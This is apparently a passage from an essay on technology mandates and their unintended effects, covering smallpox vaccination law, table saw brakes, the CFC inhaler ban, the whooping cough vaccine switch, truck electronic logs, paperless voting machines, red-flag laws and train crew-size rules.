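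The death rate among young children fell by 89 per cent from the first period to the last, while the rate among adults aged 25 to 44 rose. Cleaner streets or a weaker virus should have helped adults too, so infant vaccination was probably the main cause. Vaccination was free throughout, which suggests that the legal duty and its enforcement caused much of the fall after 1853. Some of the last fall may be due to better isolation of patients and to immunity among survivors of the great epidemic of 1871–72.

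Most of the decline in smallpox deaths came before vaccination was compulsory. *A Century of Vaccination* (1896) puts the eighteenth-century death rate at over 2,000 per million. If that holds for England, nearly nine-tenths of the fall to 89 per million had happened by the early 1850s, when vaccination was still voluntary.

Leicester largely gave up infant vaccination and relied instead on finding cases quickly, taking patients to hospital and keeping their families at home. This worked fairly well, but it still depended on vaccine. Glover, in *Small-Pox and Vaccination at Leicester* (1894), reports that officials revaccinated the nurses, the inspectors and the other people in a patient's house. In one Leicester outbreak, according to *Progress in Medicine*, 19 of 153 unvaccinated patients died, compared with one of 178 vaccinated patients. The gap may overstate the vaccine's effect if the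 unvaccinated patients were younger. William White, a leading anti-vaccinationist, rightly said that such comparisons should match people by age and class.

Gloucester's authorities also refused to enforce vaccination, and their city did much worse. It had 1,300 cases among 42,000 people in the first three and a half months of 1896, according to *An Object Lesson for Antivaccinists* (1896). *Rise and Growth of Vaccination Law* (Stephens, 1904) explains the weakness that the royal commission had identified in relying on isolation. A town can have enough hospital beds for an ordinary year but far too few for an epidemic.

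The 1898 Act also improved the service by having vaccinators visit homes and use calf lymph, which could not carry syphilis. The share of babies vaccinated rose from about 61 per cent in 1898 to about 75 per cent in 1903, even though magistrates had granted more than 200,000 exemptions by the end of 1898. By then, better service and exemptions for determined objectors were achieving more than repeated fines had. But after Parliament made exemption much easier in 1907, the share fell below half within a few years. Many parents were apparently indifferent rather than opposed, and had kept vaccinating because of a mild legal duty.

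### The saw that stops at a finger

A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) estimates that about 49,000 Americans a year need medical treatment after touching the blade. About 4,500 of them suffer an amputation, nearly always of a finger or part of one. At the rates it gives, about one injury occurs for every eighteen small bench saws over their ten-year life.

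Stephen Gass invented a table saw that stops its blade on contact with a person's body. The saw puts a weak electrical signal on the blade. Dry wood hardly affects the signal, but the body absorbs part of it. When the electronics detect the change, a spring drives a block of aluminium into the teeth. The blade stops within a few thousandths of a second, and its momentum pulls it below the table. In the regulator's tests, a dummy finger moving at one metre per second received a cut less than 3 millimetres deep.

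Each activation of the brake uses up a $95 cartridge and usually ruins the blade. Metal or very wet wood can also trigger the brake, so users can switch it off for those cuts.

Gass and his colleagues petitioned the CPSC in April 2003 to require protection of this kind, and their company, SawStop, had saws on the market by the next year. Other makers preferred a better blade guard, which the industry's voluntary standard required from 2010. Emergency departments treated about 30,100 blade injuries that year and 30,000 in 2021. Many users remove the guard because it hides the cut. But a study of 2017 injuries found that saws without the new guard were seven times as likely to hurt someone. If the guard made that much difference, the national count should have fallen as the guard spread, so perhaps the people who bought the newer saws were more careful.

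### Price and patents

The cheapest saws cost less than $150, and the CPSC expected their price to rise to at least $400. It forecast that sales would fall by 17 to 50 per cent. Many hobbyists and small workshops said they liked the brake but wanted to decide for themselves whether to pay for it. The Small Business Administration's lawyers suggested letting firms sell ordinary saws as long as they also offered one with a brake.

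CPSC still put the net benefit at $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. That is somewhat too high, because CPSC assumed in its final table that the brake prevents all the harm, but in its text that it prevents 90 per cent. Using 90 per cent gives about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion. CPSC also reports one test, based on the makers' claim that replacement parts cost $36 a year, in which the rule's costs exceed its benefits. That looks like another error, since parts at that price would add only about $190 to the lifetime cost of a bench saw, and the net benefit per bench saw is at least $1,900.

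The agency's figure for pain and suffering is more doubtful. It was taken from jury awards and makes up 69 per cent of the injury costs. Without it, the brake on a bench saw brings benefits of roughly $980 and costs $338 to $1,210, so the rule might not be worth it for the cheapest saws.

The makers' strongest objection concerned patents. Bosch had sold a saw that dropped its blade without ruining it, but a federal trade agency barred its import in January 2017 after SawStop brought a patent complaint. The Austrian firm Felder used magnets to pull the blade down, but only on a saw costing more than $25,000. Stuart (2024), in *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech*, reports that rival makers also said SawStop had refused to license its technology. In *Advocacy Comments on CPSC’s Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024), the SBA Office of Advocacy asked the regulator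 to include the licensing costs it had left out. Economists often leave out such fees because one firm's cost is another's income, which is reasonable for a national total but omits part of what a carpenter may pay for a saw.

In February 2024, SawStop promised to give the public one important patent on the day the rule took effect (SawStop, 2024). According to the *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024), the company owned more than 100 patents, and that May it sued Felder over three others. Diamond, by contrast, had given up its match patent more than a year before Congress acted.

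The commissioners voted three to one for a revised proposal in October 2023 but never finalised it. Feldman, who had long been sceptical, became acting chairman in 2025, and the agency withdrew the proposal on 29 September. Any new attempt must start with a new proposal, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2025).

CPSC (2026) listed among its achievements that it had prevented a "would-be table saw monopoly" by dropping a rule that it said mandated a single patented technology. But the proposed rule was a performance standard that limited the depth of the cut to 3.5 millimetres and named no device. Still, Bosch's saw was off the American market and Felder's cost as much as a car, so for several years the rule might have affected cheap saws in much the same way as a mandate for the patented technology. The regulator had no power to license patents, but Congress could have dealt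 with that problem, so withdrawing the rule was not the only remedy.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist who ran the staff of the Federal Trade Commission, offered an explanation for such alliances in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). In parts of America, Baptists campaigned for laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because the closures removed their competition. The Baptists supplied a moral reason that politicians could repeat in public, and the bootleggers supplied money and influence. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle says that lasting social regulation needs both groups. He adds that the details of a law show what the bootleggers want. For example, they would not support a ban on Sunday drinking, because that would hurt their sales.

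Railway couplers fit the theory well, since injured brakemen had a moral case and railways that had already bought the equipment wanted their rivals to buy it too. Vaccination fits badly because public vaccinators were paid so little that profit is a weak explanation for the compulsory law of 1853, even though opponents accused doctors of acting for money and the 1840 ban on variolation removed some of the doctors' competitors. The 1853 law nonetheless lasted, with amendments, until 1948.

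The proposed table saw rule had both kinds of supporter. The Consumer Federation of America (2024) backed it on safety grounds, and SawStop would have profited from it, yet after 22 years there was no rule. Yandle also expected patent holders to oppose performance standards, because rivals can meet them without using the patented technology. SawStop asked for a performance standard, perhaps because it had enough patents to make that difficult.

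Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* points out that the 1983 version of the theory leaves out voters, who seem to have mattered in the table saw case. Only about 66 of the 437 public comments on the 2017 proposal were in favour. The theory also needs to allow for opponents' profit motives. Members of the main trade group opposing the rule sold about 80 per cent of American table saws, and most of them would have had to redesign their products. They also made a moral argument, about affordable tools and freedom to choose, which appealed to the new administration. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) finds that which moral arguments win can vary greatly between administrations.

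### When the sponsor stands to profit

When a sponsor profits from a rule, officials have a reason to check any evidence that only the sponsor could supply. The profit does not show that the rule is bad. If a device does prevent injuries, its maker will usually gain from a law requiring it, and few others will lobby for one for twenty years.

For table saws, the injury counts came from hospitals, the highest cost estimates came from the rule's opponents, and the regulator tested the brakes itself. SawStop supplied two other important pieces of evidence: its report of more than 7,000 activations without a severe injury, and Gass's estimate that hands rarely approach the blade faster than about 0.37 metres per second. The case for the rule does not depend heavily on either, because even if the brake prevented only half of the harm, it would bring about $1,750 of benefit per bench saw, more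 than the highest cost estimate of $1,210.

If a company lobbying for a rule would profit from it, that is a better reason to examine the rule's terms closely than to reject it. Before it votes, a government can ask for binding licences that cover every patent a rival would need, at a stated price. SawStop's offer covered one patent and would have taken effect only on the day the rule did. Rival makers would have had to redesign their saws before then.

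## What was lost, and which mandates disappointed or were undone

Opponents of the table saw rule warned that hobbyists would lose the $150 saw. The rule never took effect, so nobody knows how much that would have mattered. American asthma patients did lose a cheap product, and researchers measured the effects.

### The $15 inhaler

Albuterol, called salbutamol in Britain, opens the airways within minutes during an asthma attack. The patents on the first albuterol inhalers expired in 1989, and by 1997 Americans could choose among four generic versions, which typically cost $15 or less, according to Wouters, Feldman and Tu in *Product Hopping in the Drug Industry*. These inhalers pushed the drug out of the can with CFCs, which the Montreal Protocol allowed under its essential-use exemption.

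Drug companies then developed inhalers with a different propellant, hydrofluoroalkane (HFA), and won approval for the first in 1996. The drug was the same and worked about as well, but new patents covered the propellant and the device. In 2005 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a ban on CFC albuterol inhalers from the end of 2008. All the generics used CFCs, so the ban took them all off the market.

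The makers of the new inhalers had lobbied for the ban through the International Pharmaceutical Aerosol Consortium, which spent hundreds of thousands of dollars. Brand-name albuterol sales had fallen below $200 million a year by the early 2000s, but by 2010 they exceeded $1 billion. Wouters and colleagues put total sales from 2007 to 2021 at about $15 billion. Several companies said they had spent $250 million to $400 million developing their new inhalers.

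Anupam Jena, a doctor and economist at Harvard, led the main study of the ban's effects on patients, which used private insurance claims from 2004 to 2010 for 109,428 adults and 37,281 children with asthma. The average out-of-pocket payment rose from $13.60 per prescription in 2004 to $25.00 just after the ban, then fell to $21.00 by the end of 2010. Most patients switched to the new inhalers. The ban reached everyone at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, so the researchers looked at how inhaler use varied with the prices that different health plans charged. When a plan's price was $10 higher, use was lower by 0.92 percentage points among adults and 0.54 among children. They found no effect on hospital stays, emergency visits or doctor visits.

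For insured patients, then, the loss was mostly money. The study could not show what happened to people without insurance, who had to pay the full price. Co-author Pinar Karaca-Mandic called this an important limitation in Harvard Medical School's *Out of Breath and Out of Pocket*. Dooley (2006), in *The Beat*, reported that the new inhalers cost up to three times as much as the old ones. If the price rose from $15 to $45, someone who used an inhaler a month would have paid an extra $360 a year. Uninsured people seem the most likely to have gone without inhalers, but nobody tracked whether they did.

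The environmental gain was small. The FDA estimated that American inhalers released about 1,200 metric tons of CFCs a year, roughly 0.1 per cent of world emissions in 1986. The comparison with 1986 understates the FDA's case a little, because by 2005 rich countries had given up nearly all other uses of CFCs and inhalers made up a much larger share of what was left. But the new propellant is also a strong greenhouse gas.

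Wouters and colleagues argue that the FDA should have waited several years, until generic HFA inhalers were closer. The FDA approved the first one in 2020, more than eleven years after the ban. Waiting that long would have been awkward, because a factory would have had to keep making medical-grade CFCs and other countries would have had to keep agreeing to the exemption. But the FDA could have asked for something in return for the ban, such as a price limit or an early licence for generic makers. Companies that want a law sometimes agree to such terms, as Diamond did when it promised to license its match patent.

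In 2024 three large manufacturers promised to cap most patients' payments at $35 a month. Adjusted for inflation, that is a little more than the $15 a generic cost in 1997. Some companies are now promoting newly patented inhalers with greener propellants, and Wouters and colleagues warn that a ban on HFA inhalers could repeat the episode.

### A gentler vaccine that wore off sooner

Whooping cough, or pertussis, is a bacterial infection that can kill babies. The vaccine that American children received from the 1940s contained whole killed bacteria. It cut reported cases from more than 100,000 a year to 1,010 in 1976, but it often had unpleasant side effects. In 1981, researchers in Los Angeles reported that almost half of the 15,752 doses they studied caused a fever. About one dose in 1,750 led to a seizure, and about as many left the child limp and unresponsive for a while. Children generally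 recovered from both.

Parents' worse fear was brain damage. In 1974 British doctors described 36 children who had developed serious neurological illness after the vaccine, and lawsuits later drove most American manufacturers out of the business. The fear was probably mistaken in most cases. In 2006 Samuel Berkovic and colleagues tested 14 patients whose brain damage had been blamed on the vaccine and found that 11 had mutations in a gene that causes severe childhood epilepsy.

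Japanese scientists had meanwhile developed an *acellular* vaccine, which contains only a few purified proteins from the bacterium. The FDA licensed acellular vaccines for booster doses in 1991 and for babies in 1996. The federal advisory committee on vaccines said in 1997 that it preferred them for every dose, and by 2000 it recommended only them. Manufacturers then stopped selling the whole-cell vaccine in the United States. No federal law banned the whole-cell vaccine or required the acellular one. But states already required pertussis vaccination for school, so once the old vaccine was gone, those laws in effect required the new one.

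The decision looked sound on the evidence available. An Italian trial had randomly assigned about 15,000 babies to different vaccines and followed them for an average of 17 months. Two acellular vaccines each prevented 84 per cent of cases, while an American whole-cell vaccine prevented only 36 per cent. That whole-cell vaccine was unusually weak, and others had done much better elsewhere. Side effects also fell as promised. After Canada switched, hospital admissions for fever-related seizures linked to pertussis vaccination dropped by 79 per cent.

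Nobody had measured how well the new vaccine would protect a ten-year-old. After a large outbreak in 2010, Nicola Klein and colleagues at Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health provider, compared 277 children aged 4 to 12 who had tested positive for pertussis with thousands who had not. The odds of infection rose by an average of 42 per cent for each year since the fifth dose. If that dose at first removes 95 per cent of a child's risk, the remaining 5 per cent grows to 29 per cent after five years (0.05 × 1.42⁵ = 0.29), so protection falls to 71 per cent. If protection starts at 90 per cent, it falls to 42 per cent.

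This first study did not show that the old vaccine would have lasted longer. In a second study, from 2013, teenagers who had received four acellular doses as small children had nearly six times the odds of infection of those who had received four whole-cell doses. The two groups differed somewhat in age, and parents whose children got the new vaccine early may have differed in other ways. A study from Queensland, Australia, dealt with the age problem by looking only at children born in 1998, just before the state switched, when some babies got one vaccine and some the other. In the outbreak of 2009 to 2011, the acellular group still had more than three times the whole-cell group's rate of whooping cough.

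The acellular vaccine may have a second weakness. In an experiment published in 2014, FDA researchers infected vaccinated baboons. Neither vaccine prevented infection, but animals given the whole-cell vaccine cleared the bacteria in about 18 days, compared with 35 for those given the acellular vaccine. The animals given the acellular vaccine stayed well but passed the infection on to others. If children respond the same way, the acellular vaccine protects the children who receive it better than it protects the babies around them.

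The United States recorded 48,277 cases of whooping cough in 2012, the most since 1955. Better tests and more alert doctors account for some of those cases, so we can't tell from the count alone how much damage the switch from the whole-cell vaccine did. Keeping the old vaccine might also have been worse, because many parents might have refused it even though its protection lasted ten years. Japan suspended it in 1975 after two babies died, and many parents refused it once it returned. In 1979 Japan had more than 13,000 cases and 41 deaths. Health officials could still have kept the whole-cell vaccine for the first dose in a few regions and compared the children as they grew up. They would then have known about the problem years earlier.

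### Electronic logs for truck drivers

The inhaler and the vaccine did the main job regulators wanted. The United States mandated electronic logging devices in trucks to prevent crashes, but it is hard to find evidence that the mandate has done so.

Levinson writes in *‘Data Driven’ Review* that federal rules have limited truck drivers' hours since 1937, and that drivers, employers and customers have evaded them ever since when money was at stake. A driver may work up to 14 hours a day and drive for up to 11 of them, and must then take at least 10 hours off, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020). The report cites an estimate that tired drivers are involved in up to 20 per cent of bus and large truck crashes. Drivers used to record their hours on paper and could easily log three extra hours of driving as rest.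 An electronic logging device connects to the engine and records when the truck moves.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, petitioned for automatic records of truckers' hours more than 29 years before it got them, according to its *Electronic log mandate is finally on the books* (2016). The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck safety, issued a limited rule in 2010, but owner-operators, who drive their own trucks, challenged it. An appeals court struck it down in 2011 because the agency had not dealt with the risk that companies would use the devices to harass drivers. FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2014) then proposed a broader requirement, which Congress had ordered in 2012. The mandate took effect on 18 December 2017, and strict enforcement began in April 2018.

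Officials forecast that requiring electronic logging devices in trucks would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, tested this with four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded truck crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. They measured how much small companies changed after the mandate and subtracted the change at eight large companies that had installed the devices years earlier, assuming that weather, freight demand and policing affected both groups alike.

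Drivers obeyed the hours rules more often after the mandate. Companies with a single truck had 43 per cent fewer hours violations, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. But they also had 26 per cent more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Crashes at small companies did not fall relative to those at large ones, and may have risen.

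The likely explanation is that most long-distance drivers earn money by the mile or the load, so a driver who can no longer work an extra two hours has a reason to cover the same distance faster. The device records driving time, but the mandate does not require it to record speed.

The raw figures show larger changes than the published estimates. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, in MHL News, reports that inspectors found intentional hours violations in 10.6 per cent of inspections of independent owner-operators before the mandate and 6.0 per cent under strict enforcement. In the same group, weekly unsafe-driving violations rose from 248 to 356 (43 per cent) and weekly crashes rose by 11.6 per cent. Freight was booming in 2018, which probably put more small operators on the road, so the published estimate of 26 per cent for unsafe driving is safer to use.

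The study does not disprove the forecast, because the predicted drop was small. Officials expected the mandate to prevent 1,844 crashes a year, or about 35 a week. That is about 2 per cent of the weekly total before the mandate, which Land Line, the magazine of the owner-operators' association, gives as 1,717. The total then rose to 1,912 during the first winter and fell back to 1,703, and swings that large could easily hide a 2 per cent drop. The finding about small companies is more troubling, because they had changed their behaviour most and should have had most of the benefit.

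The mandate's effect on speeding is also disputed. CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* quotes an analyst who compared the eight months before April 2018 with the eight months after and found a "very dramatic decrease" in speeding violations across the industry. He thinks many companies bought tracking systems along with the logging devices and could now see how fast their drivers went. Both findings could be true, since an owner-operator has no boss watching his speed. But the analyst's two periods cover different seasons, and he had no control group.

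The Department of Transportation later told Congress that it could not isolate the mandate's effect on safety, because new hours rules, pandemic exemptions and a drug-testing database had all arrived in the meantime. FreightWaves' *DOT: ‘Confounding factors’ hindering safety analysis of ELD mandate* also gives official estimates that a device with a mobile connection costs about $419 a year and saves each driver about $809 in paperwork. The mandate may therefore have paid for itself even if it prevented no crashes, though its supporters had fought for it for thirty years to improve safety.

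### What drivers disliked, and how some firms cheated

Many drivers saw the device as surveillance of a place where they work and sleep. They also complained that it made the rules more rigid. Paper logs recorded time in 15-minute blocks, while the device records it to the second, and Land Line reports that drivers feel more pressure to find parking before their time runs out. The owner-operators' association, OOIDA, sued again over the new mandate, arguing that it was an unreasonable search, and lost in 2016. In Senate testimony, OOIDA asked Congress to repeal the "failed" mandate.

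Supporters of the device could answer that it also protects drivers, and some drivers told the government that it had stopped dispatchers from pushing them to break the rules. But that protection depends on accurate records, and the records were often false. Manufacturers certified their own devices, and for years regulators listed them without testing them. After a tired truck driver hit a bus in 2022, investigators found that his company had been creating fictitious co-drivers. When a driver ran out of hours, he called the office, and someone there logged in one of them. *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System* (Lockridge, 2025) describes the case and quotes an inspector who says that falsified electronic logs "usually look perfect".

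In December 2025 the regulator began screening applications and checking them against devices it had already banned, but it still did not test the new devices. It revoked 79 devices between January 2025 and May 2026, according to CDLLife's *Truckers back to paper logs as FMCSA removes 12 ELDs* (2026). Then, on 12 November alone, it removed 133. *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that some providers allegedly ran a telephone line that drivers' companies could call to have driving time erased. Others produced logs in which trucks travelled at up to 130 miles an hour, which made driving time look shorter. Canada already requires independent certification, and *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the American Trucking Associations, which represents the larger firms, now wants it too.

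The government has also loosened the rules around the device. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates One Year of Delivering* (2026) says that trucks from before the 2000 model year will stay exempt, and announces trials in which drivers may pause the 14-hour clock for 30 minutes to three hours. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Hours of Service Pilot Programs* (2026) says these are expected to begin in 2027. If time pressure causes the speeding, a pause is sensible to try. But the department also withdrew a proposal to limit the speed of heavy vehicles, which would have directly addressed the increase in speeding that Scott and colleagues found. The department said that trucks slower than the traffic around them are dangerous.

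### Voting machines with nothing to recount

The 2000 presidential election came down to 537 votes in Florida, where officials held punch cards up to the light to decide whether half-detached scraps counted as votes. Two years later Congress passed the Help America Vote Act, which paid states to replace their old machines rather than banning them. Under the U.S. Code, the money was available to states that had used punch-card or lever machines in November 2000. States that accepted it had to replace all of those machines by the 2004 elections, although Congress let states with good cause wait until 2006 and later extended that deadline to 2008 and then 2010, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Help America Vote Act*.

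Many counties had good reasons for buying touchscreen machines that stored votes only in electronic memory. A touchscreen can stop someone from voting for two candidates by mistake, and with headphones a blind person can vote alone. The Act also required that, by 2006, every polling place have a machine that disabled voters could use.

The evidence that touchscreens counted better was poor, however. In 2001 researchers at Caltech and MIT had compared the share of ballots that recorded no valid vote for president, which includes both mistakes and deliberate abstentions. The share was 2.5 per cent for punch cards and 2.3 per cent for electronic machines. It was only 1.5 per cent for both scanned paper ballots and the lever machines that Congress was about to pay states to scrap.

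The worse problem was that a recount could not find a touchscreen's mistakes. If a scanner gives 60 of Smith's votes to Jones, officials can count the paper ballots by hand and find the error. If a touchscreen does the same, it stores the wrong votes, and a recount adds them up again. The Act required a "permanent paper record" for recounts, but a machine could meet that requirement by printing its own memory after the polls closed. The drafters should have asked for a record that each voter could check before leaving. Lever machines had no ballots to recount either, but a jammed lever affected one machine, while a software fault could affect every machine of the same model.

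In November 2004, touchscreen voting machines in Carteret County, North Carolina, lost more than 4,400 votes because a memory unit was full. The manufacturer had told officials that the unit could hold 10,500 votes, but it had been set to hold about 3,000. Nobody could recover the lost votes, which outnumbered the margin in the race for state agriculture commissioner. Two years later, a candidate won a seat in Congress by 369 votes after about 18,000 electronic ballots in Sarasota County, Florida, recorded no choice in that race. Those were roughly 15 per cent of the county's electronic ballots, compared with 2.5 per cent of paper postal ballots. Government tests found no fault in the machines, and political scientists mostly blamed a confusing screen layout. That explanation is probably right, but without paper records the losing candidate could not check it.

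In 2006, computer scientists at Princeton showed that someone with a minute alone with a common voting machine could install software that moved votes between candidates and left no trace. Nobody has shown that this happened in a real election. But the losing side needs good reason to accept the result, and officials could not prove to a suspicious voter that no votes had been moved.

States that had adopted paperless voting machines went back to paper. Florida approved about $28 million in 2007 to replace touchscreens that counties had bought only a few years earlier. Georgia, which had spent about $54 million on paperless machines in 2002, spent about $107 million on a new system with paper in 2019. In November 2020 its officials counted about five million ballots by hand and confirmed the presidential result, which they could not have done with the old machines. By 2024 about 98 per cent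 of American voters lived in places that kept a paper record.

Congress had provided more than $3 billion under the Act, but this also paid for voter databases and training, so nobody knows exactly how much went on machines that states later threw away. Some of the money did a lot of good. Scrapping punch cards helped reduce the share of ballots without a valid presidential vote from 1.9 per cent in 2000 to 1.1 per cent in 2004, a difference of about a million votes. Counties that bought scanners got this benefit without having to buy a second set of machines.

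### Getting the old technology back

Paper voting returned fairly easily because many counties had used scanned paper ballots all along, so companies still made the scanners and officials knew how to run them. New York City still had its old lever machines in a warehouse and brought them back for the 2013 mayoral primary, three years after retiring them, because officials feared they could not finish counting with the new scanners in time for a run-off. But returning to paper could not recover the votes lost in Carteret County, just as lifting the fertiliser ban could not recover Sri Lanka's lost rice harvest.

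Truck drivers used to log their hours on paper, and regulators kept paper as a fallback for when the new devices fail. When regulators revoke a device, its users go back to paper or simple logging software and have about sixty days to install another device. This let regulators remove 133 devices in a day without taking thousands of trucks off the road. Congress could repeal the whole mandate just as easily, but the cheating that paper logs allowed would return.

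Patients could not get the cheap CFC inhaler back in the same way. That would have meant changing the FDA's rule, winning a new exemption under the treaty and persuading a company to restart production for a market that might close again. Patients instead had to wait for cheap versions of the new inhaler. Because patents expire, a government could have estimated, before announcing the ban, roughly when this loss would end.

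The switch to the acellular whooping cough vaccine is the hardest to reverse. Factories in India and elsewhere still make the older whole-cell vaccine for much of the world, and in 2015 the World Health Organization advised countries that were using it to continue. But American doctors can't order it, because no manufacturer is licensed to sell it in the United States. A company that wanted to sell it there would probably have to run new trials and then persuade parents to accept more fevers in return for longer-lasting protection. Switching back might not help children who have already had the acellular vaccine, because the first doses seem to shape how the immune system responds to later ones. Doctors have instead added a booster at age 11 or 12 and a dose during every pregnancy, and the pregnancy dose protects newborns well.

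Officials could have paid one company to keep its American licence and a small production line. But in 2000 that would have looked like paying to keep a vaccine that gave more babies fevers than its replacement did and, in the Italian trial, prevented less than half as many cases.

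## Laws that required a human and held back the machine

Every law discussed so far brought in a new technology or removed an old one. Legislatures have also held back new technology by requiring people to keep doing a job that a machine could do, or to watch the machine while it works. They usually give safety as the reason. But such a law's strongest supporters are often the workers whose jobs it protects, so it can be hard to tell whether it also prevents accidents.

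### Walking ahead of the engine

By the 1860s steam traction engines were hauling farm machinery and heavy goods along British roads. The Locomotive Act of 1861 limited their weight and set a speed limit of 10 miles an hour, or 5 in towns. In 1865 Parliament cut the limits to 4 and 2 miles an hour and required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag to warn people with horses. Magistrates could fine offenders up to £10.

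The engines were a real danger on the roads. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a note in the Washington University Law Review, draws on the House of Commons debate of April 1865. Some of the engines weighed 12 to 14 tons. Sir George Grey, the home secretary, mentioned fatal accidents in narrow lanes, and another member described machines nine feet wide on roads twelve feet wide. Horses were common on the roads, and a frightened one could overturn a carriage.

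Members knew much less about what would prevent accidents. Different members proposed that the man on foot should walk at least 100 yards ahead, at most 100, at least 60, at most 60, directly in front, or wherever the crew thought best. One member, Acton Ayrton, argued that slow engines would obstruct other traffic, and that in London ten miles an hour might be better than two. Parliament could have let a few towns try ten miles an hour, but it set the same limit for all of them. According to a newspaper article cited in the note, carriage operators and railway companies had lobbied hard for the Act. Both stood to lose business to steam vehicles on the roads.

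In 1878 Parliament dropped the flag and let the man on foot walk as little as twenty yards ahead, where he was to help with nervous horses. The flag requirement had therefore gone before Karl Benz built his first car in the 1880s, though a British driver still needed someone to walk ahead. In 1896 Parliament freed light vehicles from the old rules and set a limit of 14 miles an hour, which officials lowered to 12. Popular versions of the story wrongly put the red flag in front of early motor cars. *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, uses this version as a warning about regulating AI.

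Critics have blamed the Acts for setting the British car industry back by thirty years, a claim that the law review note repeats without proof. The delay for petrol cars was about ten years at most, because Benz and Gottlieb Daimler introduced them only in the mid-1880s. Those years still mattered, because few people would buy a car that was slower than a horse. In November 1896 motorists celebrated the new law by driving the sixty miles or so from London to Brighton, which takes a little over four hours at 14 miles an hour. Under the old law the drive would have taken fifteen hours, and somebody would have had to walk the whole way.

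But the law was only one obstacle. The United States had no such national rule, yet American makers also sold hardly any cars before 1896. British steam coaches had already failed in the 1830s, partly because of heavy road tolls. The economic historian S. B. Saul blamed the industry's later weakness largely on engineers who cared more about the car than about producing it cheaply. Britain probably lost several years of experience with petrol cars because of the Acts. It may have lost more with light steam carriages, which engineers could already build in the 1860s.

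Much of the harm came from how broadly the 1865 Act was drafted. It covered every road vehicle moved by steam "or any other than Animal Power", so rules meant for a 14-ton engine also applied to a one-ton car. If Parliament had based the limits on weight or stopping distance, light cars would have been exempt without a new law.

### Two people on every train

American states began passing "full-crew" laws in the early 1900s, with the support of the railway unions. In 1907 Arkansas required an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen on most freight trains of 25 cars or more. By then air brakes did much of the brakemen's work, and diesel locomotives later eliminated the fireman's job of tending the fire. Railways argued in court that the extra men no longer made trains safer. In 1968 the Supreme Court found the evidence conflicting and left the matter to the legislature, so Arkansas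 could keep its law without having to prove that it made trains safer.

Even so, the typical train crew shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s. The engineer drives, while the conductor looks after the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. The Federal Railroad Administration took up the question of a minimum crew size after a parked oil train rolled into Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013 and exploded, killing 47 people. The train's only crew member had set too few hand brakes before leaving it for the night. Canadian investigators could not establish that a second person would have prevented the accident.

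The regulator proposed a minimum crew of two in 2016. It cited Lac-Mégantic and an oil train fire in North Dakota that a larger crew had helped contain, but it conceded that its statistics could not show whether one-person crews were more dangerous. In 2019, under President Donald Trump, it withdrew the proposal because the accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. It also tried to override state laws on crew size. An appeals court threw out that decision in 2021, partly because the regulator had not dealt with the safety concerns that most commenters had raised.

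In 2024, under President Joe Biden, the Federal Railroad Administration required two people after all. In *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024), the agency acknowledged that it had too little data to put a money value on the benefits, but it pointed to worrying trends. Some freight trains had grown to nearly three miles long, and accidents caused by human error had risen from 0.95 to 1.34 per million train-miles between 2013 and 2022. Positive train control still broke down at times, and the agency listed eight of the conductor's safety tasks that it could not do.

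They also had about 13,500 public comments, more than 98.5 per cent of them in favour. One former engineer testified that when his horn and bell failed to move a small child off the track, his conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive to wave the child away, and saved the child's life. Pete Buttigieg, the transportation secretary, appealed to "common sense", according to Safety+Health's *FRA says new rule will ensure freight trains are ‘safely staffed’*.

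The rise in human error is poor evidence for the rule. Vantuono's *FRA Crew Size Rule* points out that no large railway was running one-person trains at the time, because union agreements prevented it. Most of the rise therefore happened with two people on board. The agency's most specific scenario is also weak support for the rule. It feared that a lone engineer might collapse in a locomotive with no alerter, a device that stops the train if the engineer stops responding. That risk is a good reason to require alerters, which cost far less than a second salary.

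Train length is a better argument for a second crew member. If a three-mile train breaks down, one person can walk back to find the fault or set hand brakes while the other stays at the controls. Stories like the one about the child show that a second person sometimes saves a life, but they don't show how often this happens.

Eight railways and trade groups challenged the rule, and on 11 August 2026 they lost by two judges to one. In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), the majority held that a safety agency does not need firm statistics before it acts. Waiting for them would mean waiting for one-person trains to crash. "An agency need not suffer the flood before building the levee", the judges wrote, quoting an earlier opinion. The dissenting judge objected that the agency had not connected the rise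 in human error to crew size. NTU's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* makes the opponents' case that one-person crews have been operating safely. (NTU is the National Taxpayers Union, whose foundation supported the railways in court.)

The rule is therefore in force. Trump's second administration defended it, although his first had refused to adopt one. BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, congratulated the administration on the win.

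The agency had much the same evidence about one-person crews all three times. In 2019 it treated the lack of data as a reason to leave railways alone, and in 2024 as a reason for caution. Neither position is unreasonable. They differ over whether the burden of proof should fall on the railway that wants to remove a person or the regulator who wants to keep one.

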